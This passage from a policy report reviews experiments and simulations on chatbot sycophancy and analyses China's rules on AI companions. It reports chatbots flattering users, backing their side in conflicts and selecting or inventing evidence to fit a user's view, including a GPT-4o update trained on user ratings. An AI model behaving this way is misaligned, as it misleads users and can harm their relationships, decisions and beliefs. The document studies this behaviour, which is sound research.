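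In an analysis published in May, OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its final checks and released the update anyway.

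Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), cites this analysis as evidence that training on what people like produces agreement. The analysis fits the mathematics of preference training set out earlier, but it was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. In a more controlled study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found evidence of a related cause: training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

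*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them. Some users feared that constant validation would encourage people to cut off friends and relatives. Others lost confidence in their work once they realised that the praise for it had been flattery. But some valued the support and compared it to techniques psychotherapists use.

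### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people in a conflict. In two, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had found at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to side with the participant or not to. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

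| Experiment | Participants | Rise in belief of being right | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and could rely on their own memories, but they were still considerable for a single chat. Some participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither a warm style nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The supportive replies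 mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared an approving chatbot only with a disapproving one. In the live chat, people's average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 with the supportive chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Without knowing how people who consulted nobody would have rated themselves, we can't tell whether the supportive chatbot did harm, the critical one did good, or both.

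Ibrahim and colleagues used a better comparison in a separate experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this result does not contradict theirs. But it suggests that some of the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval may come from the disapproval.

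### Political opinions and practical decisions

Sunstein worried that people in cocoons, who hear only agreement, grow more extreme. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this for chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control. Some got the ordinary chatbot, some a version instructed to affirm their view, and some a version instructed to question it. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with the newer GPT-5, and the third added Claude and Google's Gemini.

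Short conversations with an affirming chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. After the affirming chats, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the affirming chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased.

The ordinary chatbot, the version most people use, had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of these experiments. In their own study, each of 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policy to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided on their own, after a chat with a standard chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

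Without a chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were about one standard deviation (a measure of how much the choices in a group vary) apart on average. This gap should grow if sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean. The standard chatbot shrank it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It also reduced people's errors on questions that had a right answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

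Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. The likely explanation is that the 38% of its arguments that opposed the user's leaning were the useful ones. Someone who leans towards buying shares has probably already thought of the reasons to buy, so one good reason to wait can influence them more than two more reasons to buy.

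This is the strongest evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots make people more extreme, and the result held for moral choices as well as financial ones. But the participants had only just read about each decision, and few of them probably had much pride invested in it. Someone who has spent a month justifying their side of a quarrel may be less open to an opposing argument.

In other tasks, a chatbot's agreement could hide a mistake the user would have found alone. In psychologist Peter Wason's classic puzzle, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must work out the rule behind them. Most guess "even numbers going up by two" and test it with examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule is "any increasing numbers", so they can only learn that their guess is too narrow by trying numbers that don't fit it, such as 1, 2, 3. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*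 (2026), Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a similar task with a chatbot that supplied confirming examples, disconfirming examples or its default response. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

The two largest studies both found that the selection of facts and arguments matters more to people's opinions and choices than flattery does. Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation in their third experiment and found that one-sided facts drove the change in opinions, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and that flattery predicted them least. Removing phrases like "great question" from a chatbot's replies without changing its selection of arguments would therefore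 fix the most visible but least influential part of sycophancy.

### Three weeks of advice

Repeated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot may affect people more than a single one. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and analysed the results for 1,364 of them. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because approval could do harm.

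By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70). Ibrahim and colleagues think that when a chatbot understands people effortlessly, their friends seem like hard work. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot did expect to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them.

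Many of the other results were null. The sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, make them less intellectually humble or lead them to rate themselves further above the average person. The last result differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after a single chat, perhaps because this study compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction with other people is small, and the measure was exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the difference could matter across hundreds of millions of users. It would have to last, though, and they do not know whether it grows, fades or stays the same after three weeks.

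In another trial, Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the type of chatbot they assigned made no significant difference, but people who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The trial could not establish whether heavy use causes loneliness or lonely people use chatbots more, because the researchers did not control how much each person used the chatbot.

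### Whether people want agreement, and whether they notice it

If people prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have little reason to change them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chats, were 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

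Lee describes an experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them or an ordinary one. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, but those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

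Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference, with participants rating the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one and being somewhat less willing to use it again. The findings are compatible if people like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide. Most of the other experiments compared agreement with opposition, while this one compared a moderate amount of agreement with a large amount. The subject probably matters too, since people who want comfort after an argument may not want it when deciding how to invest. If people do prefer the current amount of agreement, competition between companies would keep sycophancy near its present level.

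People often fail to notice sycophancy unless someone asks them about it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and a large majority could not tell how the chatbots differed. When the less sycophantic chatbot rejected one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and gave the chatbot a low score for reliability. By contrast, when researchers asked people to rate chatbots with a purpose-built questionnaire, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the ratings for high and low sycophancy differed by 2.32 standard deviations, which is very large. Ordinary people can therefore judge sycophancy in a test of a chatbot, even if they would miss it in their own chats.

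Telling users about sycophancy does not protect them much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, some saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, and some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that this could harm their relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but people who saw them felt just as right about the conflict and were no more willing to make amends.

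### How a rational person could reach a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, offer a mathematical account of the worst cases, in which people become convinced that they have made a great discovery or live in a false universe. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether only careless or vulnerable thinkers are at risk. They simulated a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Each round has four steps:

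1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the view she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
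4. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She begins undecided, and the researchers count her as deluded once she is 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes twelve more pieces of evidence for it than against it. Within 100 rounds, half of all users reach that point with a chatbot that always flatters, compared with almost none with an impartial one. The user's first remark is equally likely to favor either side, but the flattering reply makes her a little more confident of whatever she said, and so more likely to say it again. Chatbots that make random errors cause fewer delusions than chatbots that make flattering ones, which the researchers take as evidence that agreement has an effect beyond that of inaccuracy.

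Requiring chatbots to state only facts would reduce the danger but not remove it. Suppose the vaccine is safe, the user says it is dangerous, and the chatbot must choose between two true pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way. At least one of them will do so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the chatbot can then support her with a true story about a bad reaction. An impartial chatbot would give her such a story only 40% of the time. Once she leans far enough towards the false belief, a sycophantic chatbot that never lies will still give her more evidence for it than against it.

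Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how sycophantic it is. These users were much less likely to become deluded. They noticed constant flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot, but some still became deluded when it flattered them up to about half the time. Selective truths were more dangerous to these users than made-up claims because the selection was harder to detect.

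The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and she cannot close the app. Because she reasons perfectly, Chandra and colleagues regard her as an upper limit on how well people could resist the chatbot's influence, but a real person who reasons badly and talks to someone sensible may be safer than a perfect reasoner who talks only to a chatbot. The simulated chatbot is also more one-sided than the standard one that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, which raised many opposing arguments. The model can be used to explain how a delusion could grow from agreement alone, but not to predict how many people will develop one.

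### What memory and personalisation add

Most of these experiments used chatbots that had no information about the user at the start. Many assistants now store notes about their users, such as "works as a nurse" or "thinks her brother is selfish", and use them in later conversations. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

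*Recalling Too Well* (2026) measured the effect of such notes by giving models either extracted memories or the plain chat history. On average, models were 2.38 times as sycophantic with memories as with the chat history on science questions, and 1.55 times as sycophantic on moral questions. The smaller relative increase on moral questions affected more answers, because models given memories and the usual memory prompt answered 31.2% of those questions sycophantically, compared with only 3.9% of the science questions.

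The way a system presents the notes matters too. When the researchers kept the memories but used the prompt designed for chat history, the rate on moral questions fell to 20.0%. They suspected that the notes increase sycophancy by leaving out so much of the original conversation. But when they summarised conversations instead, sycophancy did not rise steadily as the summaries got shorter, and it always stayed below the level with extracted memories. The problem may therefore be what the notes preserve. For example, "Thinks her brother is selfish" keeps her opinion but omits the story that might have led a reader to doubt it.

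Information about the user does not always make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that memory profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. Information about the user did not make OpenAI's GPT-5.1 more sycophantic either.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared personalised with ordinary replies from nine models. On moral dilemmas, seven of the nine used significantly more emotionally validating language when they had personal information about the user, and the effect was strongest in two Qwen models. But Kelley and Riedl found no systematic change in how the models assigned blame. On general requests for advice, the personalised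 replies were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

A model may agree more often when given a user's profile because it is adapting to that user, or because a description of anyone makes it more agreeable. The test design in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) distinguishes the two by having the model answer the same question with no description, with the user's own description, and with that of a very different person. If the wrong description raises agreement just as much, the increase comes from the presence of a profile rather than its contents.

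None of these tests measured how personalised agreement affects people. In the three-week experiment, the chatbots forgot each conversation after it ended, yet people still felt that the sycophantic one understood them better and better. A chatbot that remembered them might strengthen that feeling, but nobody has yet run the experiment with memory switched on.

### How this compares with the evidence on feeds

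Sycophancy is much easier to study than information cocoons. Researchers can change a chatbot's behaviour for half of their participants by writing an instruction, but to change a feed they have needed Meta's cooperation, an imitation of YouTube, or a platform such as X that happened to offer two feeds.

Outsiders can also test for sycophancy directly, whereas with a feed it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's taste. A tester can measure a chatbot's flip rate, which is how often the facts in its answers change with the user's stated opinion. The user's taste doesn't justify those changes. Testers can also check a remedy quickly. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies endorsing delusions by 73.8%. Personal advice is harder to test than facts, since someone must first decide how much support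 a person deserves.

Outsiders usually run such tests through a developer's programming interface, without the memories and hidden instructions of the app that people use. The tests may therefore underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is toward someone who has used it for a year.

The evidence does not show that chatbots sway people more than feeds do. In the experiments on imitation YouTube, one-sided recommendations had almost no effect on opinions compared with balanced ones. The largest effects of sycophancy come from comparing a chatbot that agrees with one that objects. When researchers compared an ordinary chatbot with no relevant conversation, they found that political attitudes did not change and decisions were less extreme. Nobody has tested both technologies with the same people, the same issues and the same kind of comparison, which a fair test would require.

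The evidence is also less directly applicable to China than the studies of Kuaishou and Douyin, which at least concern platforms that the CAC regulates. Cheng, Rathje, Ibrahim and their respective colleagues all recruited Americans, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the effects could differ in size or even direction where people seek support differently.

The long-term effects of feeds are better documented than those of chatbots. No public study of chatbots is equivalent to the year-long study of Kuaishou users, although chatbot companies hold the conversations that would make one possible. On Kuaishou, the narrowing began only after about two months. If sycophancy takes as long to change users, experiments of three or four weeks would have been too short to detect the change.

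## What do China's generative AI rules already say about flattery and dependence?

The closest Chinese rule to a ban on sycophancy applies to AI companions and excludes most services that people use for questions, work and study. Providers of general chatbots must take steps to make answers more accurate and to keep minors from relying too much on the chatbots, but none of the main rules requires providers to check whether a model agrees too readily. Since July 2026, companion services have been banned from catering excessively to users. On the most natural reading, the ban applies only where the catering harms the user's real relationships. The mandatory safety assessment for providers does not include a test for such catering. Providers of the large chatbots responded to the new rules by removing custom characters. The penalties the CAC has publicised since then concern other problems,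 such as obscene or false content.

### Duties that already apply to general chatbots

The Recommendation Provisions may apply to chatbots, even though a chatbot does not recommend anything in the ordinary sense. Article 2 defines recommendation technology as the use of certain kinds of algorithm to provide users with information. The first kind listed is "generative or synthetic" (生成合成类), which fits a language model that writes an answer. The other four kinds personalise, rank, filter or schedule. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, go through the list in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations").

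Three of the duties described earlier apply to a chatbot with little adaptation. Its provider may not set up a model that leads users into addiction or excessive spending, must tell people that it uses an algorithm and explain the main mechanisms, and must file the algorithm if the service can shape public opinion. All three carry penalties. But a model can agree with everything a person writes without causing addiction or overspending, and a provider can describe the model's mechanisms without mentioning that they favour agreement.

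The Generative AI Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 4, providers must take effective measures to make this content more accurate and reliable. That covers the simplest kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot gives up a correct answer because the user objects. However, the article sets no required level of accuracy. The April 2023 draft was stricter and required generated content to be true and accurate. The accuracy requirement also helps little with personal advice, which often has no right answer.

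Article 10 requires providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on the service or addicted to it. The draft had covered users of all ages, but the final version does not protect adults, such as a woman who asks a chatbot to judge every quarrel with her husband.

Article 8 may offer more against sycophancy, although it is about data labelling. It requires developers to write clear rules for data labellers, train them and check samples of their work. Raters who compare answers for preference training are arguably labelling data, so a developer could instruct them not to favour an answer merely because it agrees with the user, though the Measures do not require this. Such an instruction might reduce the raters' preference for agreement, but it would not help when they share the user's false belief.

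The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, has no legal force but covers both feeds and chatbots. Version 1.0, from September 2024, lists the worsening of information cocoons among the risks of AI, because a system that analyses people's preferences and habits can tailor the information each person receives. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added emotional dependence on products that imitate people. Neither version appears to treat excessive agreement as a separate risk. Version 1.0 describes cocoons as a result of profiling, which does not fit a chatbot that has no information about a user and agrees with whatever she types.

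Some developers may also face an ethics review under trial rules that ten government departments issued in April 2026. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, explain these rules in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("Regulatory themes and compliance boundaries for anthropomorphic AI"). Outside experts must check research on systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The lawyers think companion robots may fall directly into this category, and they expect reviewers of emotional AI to ask whether the algorithm could damage mental health or manipulate feelings. A reviewer could therefore ask for a sycophancy test, but the six areas of review, which include human well-being, fairness and privacy, do not mention one.

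### Which services count as companions

The Anthropomorphic AI Measures are more specific. Article 2 applies them to AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication and offer the public continuous emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no continuous emotional interaction.

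The draft of 27 December 2025 did not include the word "continuous" in its scope clause, which Jia and Long (2026) quote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. It could have covered any product that imitated human traits and interacted emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could place significant new burdens on the makers of chatbots as well as companions. The final text narrows the scope, but it does not specify how often or how long people must interact with a service before it counts as continuous.

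If a woman uses a general chatbot to word a complaint to her landlord, that use is plainly outside the Measures. It is less clear whether the Measures apply if she then talks to it every night about her marriage and it remembers what she said the night before. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that continuity separates a companion from a tool (Lin, Peng and Feng, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*, "Changes in anthropomorphic services"). In Zhang's view, a tool that quietly adds emotional memory and becomes a companion would break the rules.

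In *从"功能漂移"到"成本倒逼"* ("From 'functional drift' to 'cost pressure'"), Zhang Ying (2026) reads the definition as depending more on what the provider designed the service to do than on how people use it. The definition's wording supports both interpretations, because imitating a personality is a matter of design, but the exclusion for question answering depends on what the service actually involves.

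Zhang Ying's main objection is that general chatbots can do the same harm as companion apps. The article cites a review of 71 news reports describing 36 mental health crises, and gives ChatGPT's share of the cases as 71.8%. That percentage matches 51 of the 71 reports but no whole number of the 36 cases, so it probably describes press coverage, which would favour the best-known chatbot, and cannot show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than a companion app. But the reports do show that people have had crises while using a general chatbot, and Anthropic found in its own analysis that Claude was most sycophantic when people asked for relationship advice. A rule limited to companion apps leaves out many of the conversations in which excessive agreement matters.

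### Is catering banned in itself?

Some Chinese writers use the word "cocoon" for the effects of AI that caters to users, as well as for narrow feeds. *People's Daily Overseas Edition* (2026), in *给"AI陪伴"划定安全边界* ("Drawing safety boundaries for 'AI companionship'"), warns that AI creates an "emotional cocoon" (情绪茧房) by catering unconditionally to children, who come to resist real relationships because these involve disagreement, and then talk to the AI even more. The article also reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 schoolchildren by Sun Hongyan's team at the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. The survey does not show that the AI's agreement harms children.

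The ban itself is in Article 8(5). Guo Qian (2026) gives the Chinese wording in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* ("New rules on anthropomorphic AI services take effect"), a report for *Economic Information Daily*. It has three parts:

- 过度迎合用户, excessively catering to users;
- 诱导情感依赖或者沉迷, inducing emotional dependence or addiction;
- 损害用户真实人际关系, harming users' real relationships.

A Chinese listing comma (、), which separates items of the same kind, comes between the first two parts, and an ordinary comma comes before the third. The text has no "and", "or" or "thereby" between the parts, so a translator has to decide how they relate.

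The complete Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, presents the item as a chain in which catering to the user induces dependence, which harms relationships. Zhang Ying treats excessive catering and inducing dependence as separately banned and does not mention harm to relationships as a condition. Duan and colleagues keep the Chinese punctuation but put the whole item under the heading of emotional dependence.

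These readings can lead to different results for the same companion app:

| What happens | Catering is banned in itself | Catering is banned if it harms relationships | Catering is banned only if it causes dependence and harms relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app praises a man's hopeless business plan. He loses his savings but keeps his friends. | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| It takes his side in a quarrel, and he stops speaking to his sister. He uses the app for ten minutes a week. | Breach | Breach | No breach |
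| It agrees with everything he says. He talks to it all night and stops seeing his friends. | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The middle reading fits the Chinese best. Article 8(6) forbids services from inducing unreasonable decisions "by means such as" emotional manipulation (通过情感操纵等方式). The drafters could have used the same construction in Article 8(5) if they had seen catering only as a means of inducing dependence. But they listed the two side by side, and the closing phrase about harm to relationships appears to qualify both. A regulator could still argue that the phrase only explains why catering is wrong, and a company facing a fine would prefer the narrowest reading. The CAC does not appear to have published an interpretation.

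On the middle reading, an inspector would have to link damage in someone's life to an app agreeing with its user. The experiments described earlier offer limited help. People whose chatbot took their side were less willing to apologise, which could well prolong a quarrel, but three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot had little effect on people's social lives. Results like these come from comparing groups, so they would not show whether an app caused a particular man to stop speaking to his sister.

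The Measures also do not define "excessive". A companion that comforts a grieving widow caters to her in some sense, but few people would object. One possible boundary comes from Li, Barry and colleagues, who count a response as sycophantic only when moving towards the user's view makes it less sound. Article 8(5) does not mention soundness, and a companion could repeatedly agree with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia without harming anyone's relationships.

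The phrase appears to have been added to the final text. The closest item in the December draft covered false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour and services that damage relationships. Regulators now have a term for flattery, but the drafters did not give them a method for recognising it.

### Banned goals, reminders and training data

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Providers must also be able to warn of over-dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. A goal is easy to prove if a company has written it down, but few companies would. A product team trying to get more people to return each day may never discuss dependence, even if the easiest way to reach its target is to make the companion more agreeable.

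The same article requires providers to monitor the service throughout its life and to correct systematic errors promptly. This duty may be more useful against sycophancy than the list of banned goals. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, people could see that something had gone wrong without knowing what the company intended. A Chinese regulator could argue that a similar change in an AI companion is an error the provider must find and fix.

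Under Article 18, providers must make clear that users are dealing with AI. If they find that a user is becoming over-dependent or addicted, they must remind the user, in a pop-up or another prominent way, that AI generated the content. They must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Someone who talks to an AI companion for 110 minutes three separate times a day might never see the two-hour reminder.

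Such reminders may do little to reduce the influence of flattery. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, neither an AI label nor an explicit warning about sycophancy made people feel less right about their conflict. The experiment tested a single conversation, so it does not show whether reminders over several months would help someone spend less time with an AI companion, which is a separate aim that the two-hour reminder suits better.

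The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotional states and how dependent they were, according to The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction*, and to tell users at every login that they were using AI, according to Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*. Neither requirement is in the final text. Dropping the emotional assessment protects privacy, since a company can hardly rate someone's dependence without analysing intimate conversations. But providers have to remind dependent users only once they discover the dependence, so a company that looks less closely will have to remind fewer people.

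Article 13 requires the service to generate content that calms users in extreme distress and encourages them to seek help. If a user shows clear signs of self-harm or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These duties do not conflict with the ban on catering to users, because a companion can tell a man that his anger is understandable without agreeing that his wife is plotting against him. But a model that has learned mainly to please may not make that distinction, and the Measures do not require anyone to test whether it does.

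Two articles concern training. Article 11 requires more diverse data and the use of techniques such as adversarial training, in which developers try to provoke bad answers and train the model to avoid them. Developers could use this technique to train a model not to give in when users press for agreement, but the article mentions only the safety of the output in general. Article 16 forbids providers from training on conversations that contain sensitive personal information unless the user has given separate consent or the law provides otherwise. Many companies had used such data unless people opted out, according to Duan and colleagues, and may now have to change their systems. A model trained on fewer intimate chats may learn less about what pleases lonely people, but its developers will also have fewer examples of the conversations they most need to correct.

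### Assessments, filing and fines

Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launches a companion service or adds a companion function, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider must also carry one out if there are possible risks to national security or the public interest, or if a provincial office of the CAC orders it. The provider sends the report to that office.

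Article 23 lists what the assessment must concentrate on:

1. safety measures;
2. the handling of training data;
3. how the service recognises and responds to users in extreme situations;
4. the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service;
5. protection of minors and older people;
6. complaints;
7. how the provider has corrected serious problems;
8. other matters that need assessment.

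Excessive catering is not on the list. A provider could include it among the safety measures or the other matters, and a provincial office could ask for it. But a company could also submit a report with exact figures on age and talking time without checking whose side its companion takes in a quarrel. A basic, inexpensive test would be to describe the same quarrel once from the husband's point of view and once from the wife's, and see whether the companion supports both.

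A provider might also regard an update like the one to GPT-4o as routine rather than as a significant change caused by new technology. It would then have no duty to reassess the service unless the service had already passed one of the user thresholds, and the Measures do not specify how often a large service must repeat its assessment.

Article 26 states that companion services must also file their algorithms under the Recommendation Provisions, and it provides for an annual check of the filed documents. Provincial offices also review the assessment reports every year, mostly on paper, and can order a new assessment or visit the company. App stores must confirm that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing. These checks give the authorities regular opportunities to ask about catering, although no form requires companies to address it.

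Unlike the voluntary article on repetitive feeds, the ban on catering carries a penalty. Where no other law sets one, Article 30 directs the authorities to warn or publicly criticize the provider and order it to make corrections. They may also require it to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 to 28,000 US dollars) if the breach has harmed someone's life or health. Large companies can easily afford these fines, but losing new users or the whole service would cost them far more.

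### Why the large chatbots removed their characters

The Measures had their clearest effect before they came into force. Lin and colleagues report that Tencent closed the custom agents on its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. On 3 July ByteDance announced that it would do the same on Doubao on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, and Alibaba chose the same date for Qwen. These agents were characters with names and personalities. Doubao's users could create them and give them a copy of the user's own voice. Doubao's users had until 15 October to save their data, and some wrote online that they were heartbroken.

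Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao attributed the decision to a product adjustment. Liu Dingding, an industry commentator they interviewed, thought the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) both link the withdrawals to the new rules. The timing makes that link hard to doubt, even if the rules were not the only reason.

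According to Zhang Linghan, tools for looking things up or writing documents were never the target. But users had created so many agents that the platforms could not check which had become companions, so she says it was safer to close them all. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, adds that the big platforms easily exceed the thresholds for an assessment and could have faced almost unlimited responsibility for characters their users had invented.

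The characters may still be available elsewhere, since Doubao's notice directed people to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). A dedicated app has some advantages, because it can check ages, issue reminders and undergo its own assessment. Separation also lets ByteDance present the main chatbot as a question-answering service outside the Measures. The notices concerned a feature, not how the underlying models answer. A woman who used to discuss her marriage with a custom character can still do so with ordinary Doubao, and nothing in the reports suggests that it now agrees with her less.

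Smaller companion apps have mostly changed their entry checks. *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested several in April and May and found sexualised characters, suggestive chats and a minors' mode that users could skip with one tap. EchoMe left the app stores for corrections and had not returned by 21 July. Zhumengdao introduced identity checks for adults. MoMood suspended its service in May, and when reporters tried it in July, it offered users under 18 only English practice and emotional counselling. Another app had added identity checks but still displayed sexualised characters, including a girl of 16. The reported corrections have little to do with flattery, because a companion app can verify an adult's identity and still agree with everything that adult says.

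### What the authorities have punished

The CAC has been running a campaign against misuse of AI since April 2026. On 6 July, it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Its targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on generated content. The figure is national and covers all these products, although Tian attributed it to Shanghai and to agents alone. The first phase ended before the Measures took effect, so its results cannot include penalties under them.

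The second phase targeted false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. On 2 September the CAC announced that it had removed more than 5.6 million items and acted against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its examples included agents with obscene material in their cover pictures, descriptions and conversations. Neither statement describes a case of excessive catering.

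A separate four-month campaign to protect minors began in July. Peng Yuxin (2026), in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* ("Follow-up to the investigation of AI companions"), reports that its targets include AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. As with the trending lists in the earlier campaigns, the authorities have focused on violations visible in a screenshot. To recognise excessive agreement, an official would have to read a whole conversation and probably compare it with others.

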